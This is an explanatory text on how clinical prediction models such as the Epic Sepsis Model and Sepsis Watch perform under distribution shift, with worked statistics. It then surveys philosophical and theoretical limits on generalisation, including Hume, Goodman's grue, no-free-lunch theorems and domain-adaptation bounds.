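Many clinical models return a score that doctors can use to decide whom to see first, estimate a patient's risk, or trigger an alarm. Each use depends on a different property of the score.

Deciding which patients to see first requires only a good ranking, which the AUROC measures. The AUROC is the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on how many patients are sick or healthy, so a pure label shift does not change it. Halving every score would not change it either.

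A risk estimate s has to be calibrated, meaning that P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p. Of the patients to whom the model gives 10%, for example, one in ten has the disease. A label shift breaks this calibration. When the prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the odds of disease fall from 20 : 80 to 2 : 98, so each patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.08. The ranking of patients doesn't change, but nearly all the model's probabilities are now too high. A patient to whom it correctly gave 50% now has a risk of about 7.5%, but the model still returns 50%.

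An alarm needs a decision threshold, the score at which the program alerts somebody, and this threshold determines the alarm's sensitivity and specificity. If scores run higher or lower in a new hospital than in the old one, the same threshold produces a different number of alarms and misses a different share of sick patients, even if the program ranks patients just as well.

A model can also stay calibrated in a new setting but rank patients less well. Suppose there are three types of patient, with true risks of 2%, 30% and 40%, and a model that predicts each patient's risk exactly. In an emergency department, half the patients have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 40%. The high-risk patients make up 95% of the sick and 38% of the healthy, so the AUROC is ½ + ½ · (0.95 − 0.38), or about 0.79. In an intensive care unit, half have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 40%, and the same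 calculation gives about 0.55. Every probability is still correct, but the patients' risks are now too similar for the model to rank them well, and no model using the same findings could do better.

*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* presents a model for primary care and tests two forms of it on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital. Both forms still ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but the actual number of sepsis cases was 1.4 and 1.5 times what they had predicted. Sepsis affected 37% of these patients, presumably far more than in a general practice, so a label shift is a likely reason for the underprediction.

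### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors can treat it if they recognise it early, but that is hard to do. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis score from those records every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression with the same fixed weights at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, using data from three sites.

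*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised an alarm for 18% of all hospitalized patients and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. An alarm that picked 18% of patients at random would have missed 82%. About 12% of the alarms were correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, roughly one for every 38 patients it flagged.

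The dispute that followed was about what counts as sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom's article for Michigan Medicine, quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic developed the model. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals differ in how they bill and, more seriously, sepsis that no clinician recognised would not appear in such data. The Michigan team defined sepsis by a composite of Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes accompanied by clinical signs, and they removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

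Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The two teams defined sepsis differently, so Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 can both be correct. Michigan's definition is more relevant to doctors, who want a warning about sepsis they have not noticed yet, because Epic's covered only sepsis that somebody had noticed. But Michigan's definition is not neutral either, since part of it also relies on diagnosis codes.

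Some of the model's inputs made matters worse. The original version used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Antibiotics are like the chest tube in an X-ray, which reveals a collapsed lung already under treatment. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers at Michigan suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicions. Kamran and colleagues tested the model at the same hospital and found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when they kept only the predictions made before treatment began.

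Besides a difference in patients, at least two things could explain the Michigan result: a different definition of the outcome, and the loss of a clue when scores that came too late to be useful are excluded. Evaluating the model on the same Michigan hospitalizations under Epic's definition as well would help separate these explanations. If the AUROC rose to about 0.8, the difference in patients would explain little of the result.

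### Nine hospitals and a pooled average

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) kept the definition fixed and compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues later supplied the figures for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), who print them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

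| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. More frequent sepsis cannot by itself lower an AUROC, so it must accompany something that does. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. A cancer patient may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without an infection, so patients with and without sepsis can get similar scores.

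This is plausible, but the table covers only nine hospitals. The correlation between the frequency of sepsis and the AUROC is about −0.8, but it weakens to about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. The evidence comes mainly from those two hospitals, which have a lot of sepsis and poor results but probably also differ from the other seven in many other ways. Hospital H has less sepsis than E, yet its AUROC is ten points lower, so something else must be lowering it.

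A meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues covers 22 studies of Epic's various prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC is 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). News reports put this figure next to the totals for the whole meta-analysis, which makes it look more broadly based than it is. The sepsis figure comes from three studies and 11 sites (the nine hospitals above and two samples from the University of Michigan). Even so, none of the 11 reached 0.76, the lower end of Epic's range.

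The average is not much use to a hospital that wants to know what to expect. Patel and colleagues report an I² of 99.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Results at individual sites range from 0.54 to 0.72, but the confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about their average.

The two Michigan samples also illustrate the PPV formula. Their AUROCs were almost identical (0.63 and 0.62), and both studies used a threshold of 6, but 12% of alarms were correct in the first sample and 8% in the second. Sepsis was less common in the second sample (4.9% versus 6.6%). At the first sample's sensitivity and specificity, the lower prevalence alone would reduce the PPV to about 9%, so label shift accounts for most of the gap.

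### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that replaces the regression with an ensemble of decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own records, so the training data comes from the same place where the model is used. Epic replied to the meta-analysis that the pooled studies mostly concern first-generation models and that independent researchers have validated the current one across four health systems, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

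The reply is accurate about sepsis, because all three pooled studies tested the original version. The validation it refers to is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), whose first author also led the 2021 Michigan study. It covers 227,091 encounters and defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ failure near the time a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. The old results still matter because, according to what Epic told the researchers, more than 100 organizations were using the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

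| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of sepsis starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

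The original model ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new one did better at every site. Because the patients and the definition were the same for both versions, the improvement must come from the change in model.

The four sites still differed after local training. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, while Emory needs a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of its sepsis patients. MetroHealth's model ranks patients better than Oregon's (AUROC 0.92 against 0.85), but a smaller share of its alarms are correct because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would be correct instead of a fifth, at the same sensitivity and specificity.

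Wong and colleagues suggest that the model finds sepsis more easily in people who arrive with it than in patients who develop it during a long stay. The two sites with the highest AUROCs do have the largest shares of early cases. They also have a median stay of about five hours, so many of their patients must have made short visits to the emergency department. Most of these patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour but had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. The published sensitivity does not include these patients, though a hospital would still have to treat them.

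The AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, but a doctor sees the current score, which may not be the highest. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the new version's AUROC both ways for the same 31,951 hospitalizations. It was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the share of alarms that were correct was 14.5% and 4%, respectively.

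### One set of scores, three definitions

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the dispute over definitions. The researchers trained the new version on about 250,000 local encounters from the previous year, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it from March to August 2024 in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alarms could not influence whom they treated or tested, as alarms might have done in the four-system study. The researchers compared the same scores, for 198,494 encounters, with each of three definitions of sepsis.

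| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all encounters | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The inputs are the same records, so P(X) cannot have changed. Only Y differs, and the AUROC changes by 0.09 over all encounters and by 0.15 among patients admitted from the emergency department. That is about the size of the gap between Epic's original claim and the Michigan result. This makes it credible that the definition caused that gap, but doesn't prove it, because the gap concerned another model in another hospital.

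The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, even though it learned from a different definition. Its alarms, however, are most often correct under Sepsis-3. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event. More than twice as many encounters meet Sepsis-3 as meet SEP-1, and a larger share of alarms is correct when the outcome is more common. Two hospitals could therefore report accurate figures and still disagree about which kind of sepsis the model predicts best, if one reported only the AUROC and the other only the PPV.

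The last two columns differ only in which patients they include. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Including them gives the model many easy comparisons, much as pooling X-rays from two hospitals did for the pneumonia networks. Restricting the analysis to patients whom doctors had already judged ill enough to admit lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

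The 2021 Michigan study covered hospitalized patients, and its sepsis definition included the CDC's surveillance criteria, on which the Adult Sepsis Event is based. The new version's most comparable figures are therefore in the last column, and the increase from 0.63 to 0.89 exaggerates the progress between the two versions.

The same pattern appears within a hospital stay. The AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call risk compression, in which intensive-care patients all have a high risk, so there is less difference between them to detect. This is the same covariate shift as in the example with risks of 30% and 40%.

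The relation between clinical findings and sepsis may also change from ward to ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examines nine departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, had a significant association in all nine departments. These differences would fit a concept shift, but significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the relation, so a small department will have fewer significant variables even if nothing else is different.

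Calibration was poor under every definition. A score of 60 did not mean a risk of 60%, and at every threshold Dutta and colleagues set, no more than half of the alarms were correct. For Sepsis-3, the scores (read as probabilities) differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 5 percentage points, in a population where 2.9% had the condition. A doctor can use such a score to decide whom to see first, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of a patient's risk, even in the hospitals that supplied the training records.

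The new version seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event when they kept only predictions from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors order lactate when they are worried about sepsis, so the model may still rely partly on their suspicions. The AUROC may instead have fallen because the restriction changed the mix of patients. Precision rose at the same time, which would happen if the remaining group contained a larger share of sepsis cases. In the four-system study, the same kind of check lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

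### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, seems to have retained its performance much better at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, and the researchers concluded that the model was portable, with little variation between sites.

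Duke's result is higher than the original Epic model's 0.63, perhaps partly because Duke built a better model. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, Sepsis Watch combines fixed facts about a patient with measurements that change over time and updates its risk score every hour. A network can represent patterns over time that a regression with fixed weights would miss. The inputs do not obviously explain the difference, because those of Sepsis Watch include medication, so it too could pick up signs that a doctor has begun to act.

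A simpler explanation is the department. All four Ohio sites are emergency departments, where Epic's new version also reaches an AUROC of about 0.90. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Currey and Tarabichi that tested both Epic versions in one hospital's emergency department, using Sepsis-3, and found an AUROC of 0.77 for the original and 0.90 for the new one. The original model scored 0.14 higher there than its 0.63 in Michigan, with the same weights. The hospital and the definition of sepsis also differed, so the department cannot explain the whole gain, but roughly half of the difference between 0.63 and 0.90 is unrelated to the quality of the model.

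Sepsis Watch was also developed for an emergency department, so the move to Ohio changed the state, the health system and the patients, but not the part of the hospital. The original Epic model had to work throughout the hospital, including on wards where patients had been ill for weeks. The Ohio study tested robustness to a change of site only across four emergency departments in one health system. It supports no conclusion about intensive care, where the scores of a very different model fell to 0.76.

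The range from 0.906 to 0.960 is also wider than it looks. An AUROC of 0.960 means the model puts 4% of pairs of sick and healthy patients in the wrong order, and 0.906 means 9.4%, more than twice as many. For the new Epic version, errors also slightly more than double, from 8% at an AUROC of 0.92 to 18% at 0.82. By this measure the two models are about equally variable, but Sepsis Watch has lower error rates at both ends of its range.

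Who did the testing may matter too. Most of the researchers in the Ohio study work at Duke, which developed the model, while the Michigan researchers had no part in building Epic's model. Developers know how to install their own system properly, which makes a test fairer, but they also have more reason to publish a good result than a bad one.

A fair comparison would run Sepsis Watch and the new Epic version on the same patients, use the same definition of sepsis, and count predictions in the same way. The four-system study did this for Epic's two versions, so its comparison is more useful than any between separate papers. Even if Sepsis Watch clearly performed better, that would show only that it was better at ranking patients by risk. Before using it, a fifth emergency department would still have to find out how often its patients have sepsis and how many alarms a given threshold would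 produce there.

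## What can be guaranteed outside the original conditions

Sepsis Watch had an AUROC above 0.9 in each of four emergency departments in Ohio. This is encouraging for a fifth department considering the system, but the result carries over only if that department resembles the other four in whatever respects make the model work. Philosophers have long asked what could justify assuming such a resemblance, and since the 1960s mathematicians have worked out how much they can prove with and without that assumption.

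### Which regularity to project

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that nothing justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic doesn't justify it, because the next case could be different without contradiction. The past success of such inferences doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (Spelda and Stritecky) finds the same circular reasoning in the decision to put a model to use. A good test score carries over if the conditions of use are like those the model was tested under. Evidence that this was true of earlier uses helps only if future uses resemble the earlier ones.

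In 1955, Nelson Goodman described a difficulty that would remain even if someone solved Hume's problem. Every emerald seen so far is green. Define "grue" to mean green if observed before a certain time t, and blue otherwise. If t is tomorrow, every emerald seen so far is also grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for the emeralds miners find next week. The mention of a time in grue's definition is not enough reason to reject it, because which words need a time in their definitions depends on the words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before t, and green otherwise. People who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise".

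Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* treats distribution shift as a version of this problem. A classifier could receive the place and time of each observation as features. Developers usually leave them out, which already projects the learned relation to other places and times. Often this is harmless. If the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of digits and in 20% of the test images, few people would worry, because they know that the corner has little to do with which digit was written. They would be much less confident if the numbers were the same but the feature names were meaningless.

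The pneumonia data contain a real case of the grue problem. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so the records fit both "asthma patients die less often than others" and "asthma patients die less often than others in hospital but more often at home". The second statement is probably the true one, even though it has the awkward form of grue.

Goodman's own answer was that words like "green" are established in the language because predictions using them have succeeded. Corfield thinks that more is involved. Mineralogy and optics give no reason for an emerald's colour to depend on when somebody first sees it. People expect leaves to change colour, so green leaves in May, June and July do not convince anyone that leaves will be green in November. He also notes that the coins in his pocket may all be silver, but he can add a copper one, whereas he cannot make a blue emerald. Hospital treatment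 of asthma patients is like the silver coins, since a doctor can end it by sending the patient home. The knowledge that distinguishes these cases comes from outside the data to be projected.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical counterpart of Hume's argument. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty, and the two untried kinds are both hot and bright. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not, and four of these agree with the six bowls already tried.

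| Truth about the two untried bowls | Error of predicting "neither is tasty" | Error of predicting "only the smelly one is tasty" | Error of predicting "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the smelly one is tasty | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the other one is tasty | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The prediction that only the odourless bowl is tasty also averages 50%. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs and to partly random labels. If every possible situation has equal weight, every learning method has an expected error of 50% on inputs outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-out data, would then have no more formal justification than picking the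 one that does worst.

The standard objection is that the equal weights assume learning is impossible. Giving each of the 256 labelings the same weight amounts to tossing a separate coin for each kind of bowl, so six bad bowls carry no information about the next one. Wolpert replied that anyone who believes in a different world has to justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this burden because Wolpert himself gives no good reason for equal weights, or for assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all. A weaker result holds without the weights. For every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it fails and another method succeeds.

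Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods require a model as well as data, where a model is a set of rules or distributions that the user is willing to consider. Suppose the user assumes that taste depends on at most one of the three features. The six bowls included hot, cold, bright, dull, smelly and odourless ones, and none was tasty. The only rule that fits is that no bowl is tasty, so the two untried bowls are not tasty either. If the user also allows rules with two features, "tasty if hot and bright" fits the six bowls too. The data then show only that the untried bowls are either both tasty or both not.

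The justification is relative to the model. If taste depends on at most one feature, the last two bowls are not tasty, but the six bowls are not enough to establish that assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point, that a method can be justified relative to its model but no model has an absolute justification.

Statistical learning theory provides such conditional guarantees for realistic problems. Suppose developers test one finished rule on N independent cases from a distribution P. By a standard inequality, the probability that its success rate differs from its true accuracy by more than δ is at most

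2 · e^(−2Nδ²).

With 1,000 cases and a δ of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. If the developers use the same cases to choose among a million rules, the simplest version of the theory multiplies the bound by a million. With 4,000 cases, the multiplied bound is about 0.4%. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that developers of deep networks often search sets of rules too rich for this kind of guarantee, though a separate test set can still give a reliable estimate. Either way, the theory guarantees nothing if the model's new cases come from a distribution other than P.

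Local assumptions are easier to examine than Hume's general assumption that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that Hume made a logical mistake. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that all inductions need the same one. A hospital that wants to use the asthma rule has to defend the claim that its asthma patients will get the same care as those in the data, which someone can check, rather than the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the evidence for such a claim relies on further assumptions, which need support in turn.

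Spelda and Stritecky recommend a different guarantee, due to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which requires no assumption about how the future resembles the past. Take m prediction methods that have been running for n rounds, and predict a weighted average of their predictions. Each method's weight is e^(η · s), where s is its number of past successes and η = √(8 · ln m / (n + 1)). After 100 rounds, a method with 60 successes has about ten times the weight of a single competitor with 50. For losses between 0 and 1 that satisfy a convexity condition, the success rate of the average falls short of the best method's by at most

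1.78 · √(ln m / n),

however the outcomes turn out. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points.

This does not contradict Wolpert, because in his random world no method, including the weighted average, can expect to do better than 50%. The guarantee compares the average only with the methods in the pool, all of which may be bad. It also requires the true outcome after each round. A hospital that has just installed a sepsis model has no outcomes of its own yet, so the guarantee can't help it decide whether to start using the model.

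### A limit on the error in the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit that applies before any outcomes from the target are available. It concerns a rule h that gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to some set of rules H. If ε_S(h) is its error in the source and ε_T(h) its error in the target, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

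The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the rules in H behave on source and target inputs. Each pair of rules in H has one rate of disagreement in the source and another in the target, and d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single rule in H achieves.

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of patients in the source. Two rules in H disagree on 10% of patients in the source and 30% in the target, and no other pair has a larger gap, so the divergence term is 0.20. The best rule in H is wrong on 1% of patients in each setting, so λ = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The target error of h is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27.

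To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that is wrong on 1% of patients in each setting. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. In the source, they disagree on at most 6% of patients, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their disagreement can be at most 20 percentage points higher in the target, or 26%. Adding the 1% on which h* is wrong in the target gives an upper bound of 27% on h's error there, though the actual error may be far lower.

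Labelled source cases are enough to estimate ε_S(h). Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both settings but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues describe how to approximate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Estimating the joint error usually requires at least some labelled target cases, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

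On Colored MNIST, the collection of red and green digits, ignoring λ gives a figure well below the test error. Let H contain only rules based on colour and shape. The colour rule has an error of 0.15 on the pooled training images. It disagrees with the shape rule on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so the divergence term, the difference between the two, is 0.375. The training error and the divergence term can be computed without test labels and add up to 0.525, but the colour rule's test error is 0.90. The best single rule follows shape and is wrong on 25% of the images in each setting, so λ is 0.50. The full bound is 1.025, which is correct but uninformative, since no error can exceed 1.

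A change that does not alter the inputs, such as sending the pneumonia patients home, leaves the divergence at zero, so its effect on the error appears only in λ.

The divergence can also be large when a model transfers fairly well. The network that recognised the hospital in chest X-rays was right more than 99.9% of the time, so if H contains such networks, the divergence term between those two hospitals is nearly 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Yet the pneumonia model trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.750 at NIH. AUROC isn't the error in the bound, but the modest drop suggests that a worst-case bound can be very pessimistic.

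Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term. For a sample of m′ unlabelled cases from each setting and a confidence of 95%, it is

4 · √((2v · ln(2m′) + ln 40) / m′),

where v, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich H is. For linear rules on nine features, v is 10. With 10,000 cases from each setting the term is 0.57, and with a million it is still 0.07. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what transfer depends on than for predicting a model's error.

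Processing the inputs until source and target look alike, in an attempt to lower the bound, does not guarantee success in the target, even when the source error is small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, shows this with a counterexample. In an invented blood test, source readings run from 0 to 10 and patients above 5 are sick, while target readings run from 20 to 30 and patients below 25 are sick. The rule "sick between 5 and 25" is right in both places, so λ can be zero. Subtracting 20 from every target reading makes the two ranges match, but the rule "sick above 5" is then perfect in the source and wrong for everyone in the target. Any rule based on the matched readings has source and target errors that add up to 1.

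*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions allow a learner to succeed when it has labelled cases from the source but only unlabelled cases from the target. It proves that a small distance between the source and target input distributions is not enough on its own, and neither is the existence of a rule that does well in both settings. This remains true even if P(Y | X) is the same in both. An unchanged relation is little help to a learner if most of the target's inputs never occurred in the source.

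Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related and when a rule from a small set fits the target perfectly. In some settings, though, most of these samples can be unlabelled target cases, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

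### Data that people produce by choosing

In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) asks when a test score can establish anything about a target that differs from the source. He focuses on data that accumulate without a designed sample, such as film ratings. People rate films they chose or a website recommended, so a few popular films receive many ratings and most receive few. Facts on the internet are also unevenly distributed, with some subjects appearing on many pages and others on hardly any.

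Nickel calls a complete assignment of outcomes to all cases a possible world. For film ratings, a world contains every user's rating of every film, including films the user has never seen. The assumptions and the observed data rule out some worlds, and the remaining ones have a probability distribution F. Let θ be any estimate of a model's error based on a test set, and let L be its true error in the target. A setting is test-valid for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ if, for at least one model,

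P(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is taken over the worlds in F. One model is enough, so this is a mild requirement. A setting is test-invalid if every possible model fails it.

His theorem assumes that the table of ratings has rank at most k, meaning that k numbers describe each user's tastes, k numbers describe each film, and a rating is the sum of their k products. If k is 2 and the films' numbers are known, a user with one rating provides one equation for two unknown tastes. Infinitely many solutions fit that rating, and they lead to different predictions for other films. Each user and each film therefore needs at least k ratings, and the films a user has rated must also have enough ratings of their own. Removing all users and films with fewer than k ratings, and repeating this until no more drop out, leaves the ones that qualify, which are called the k-core.

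Nickel proves that if any user or film lies outside the k-core, the setting is test-invalid for a target that weights all user–film pairs equally, and the probability of a correct estimate is zero for every tolerance. This holds for reweighted estimates as well as plain averages. When the number of ratings per user follows a power law, the share of users inside the core falls quickly as k grows. With figures chosen to match a well-known collection of book ratings, at most 58.8% of users have enough ratings at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100.

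Collecting more data of the same kind is inefficient because most new ratings go to items that already have many. Nickel calculates that, with ten million items and a typical power law, it would take at least 2 · 10²¹ draws on average to get one rating for a randomly chosen item. He recommends collecting the specific ratings that would enlarge the core.

He illustrates the theorem with MovieLens 100k, a standard collection of 100,000 film ratings. He constructed 100 rating tables of rank 50 that all reproduce the observed ratings almost exactly, then compared their values for the missing ones. For half of the missing ratings, the largest difference between tables was more than 77% of the possible maximum. The median difference between two tables ranged from 23% to 49%, depending on the pair. At rank 60, the condition for test validity holds for 67% of the technicians in the data but only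 14% of the homemakers.

The choice of rank matters. MovieLens 100k has 943 users and 1,682 films, so a table of rank 50 has about 129,000 free parameters, more than the number of ratings available to determine them. Unsurprisingly, very different tables fit the ratings. A table of rank 5 has about 13,000 free parameters, and the experiment does not show how much such tables would disagree. Nickel also treats ratings as exact, although people's ratings are not perfectly consistent.

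Nickel presents the theorem as stronger than Wolpert's because it permits an orderly world of low rank. But he gives equal weight to all the worlds that remain, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to Wolpert also applies to him. In the main version of the theorem, ratings can be arbitrarily large, and a uniform distribution over an unbounded range does not exist. He also extends the theorem to bounded ratings, which are closer to the star ratings on a website.

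The assumption that every user–film pair matters equally is also questionable. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, the model's error is r on cases that the data and assumptions pin down, and a share q of target cases is not pinned down at all. The target error then lies between

(1 − q) · r and (1 − q) · r + q.

If r is 10% and q is 5%, the error is between 9.5% and 14.5%, which may be precise enough. If q is 90%, the error is between 1% and 91%, and the test score is nearly useless. A uniform target makes q large because it gives obscure films and inactive users as much weight as popular films and active users.

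A streaming service that wants to predict ratings for the kinds of films its active customers already watch has a small q. Nickel accepts that tests can be valid for the distribution that produced the data and within high cores. A service that wants to recommend unknown films to new customers has a large q, and his warning applies to it even if its target distribution isn't uniform.

A uniform target is harder to defend for questions about facts. Nickel treats a fact as a combination of a subject, a relation and an object, and gives every combination equal weight. Most such combinations are false or absurd, like "Socrates is the capital of Tuesday". A program that always answered "false" would have a very low error on this target but would be useless. The distribution of facts on the internet does not match people's questions either, because people also ask about subjects that few pages mention.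 Someone has to find out what people ask before a test score can apply to their questions.

### Reliability and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy in a new setting is enough to trust a model's individual answers. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Computational reliabilism applies this to computer models. Grote and colleagues list the safeguards it relies on: verification and validation, tests under varied conditions, a record of successful use, and expert judgement. None of these requires knowing which features the model uses.

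Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users should be able to know that an answer is correct, and that accuracy alone is not enough for this. He discusses a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, and the model partly relied on the space above the patient's shoulders. He compares this to someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14, and so has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. He also gives the example of a company that runs 80% of the buses in a city. Blaming it for every bus accident would be right most of the time, but the 80% figure is no evidence about who caused a particular accident.

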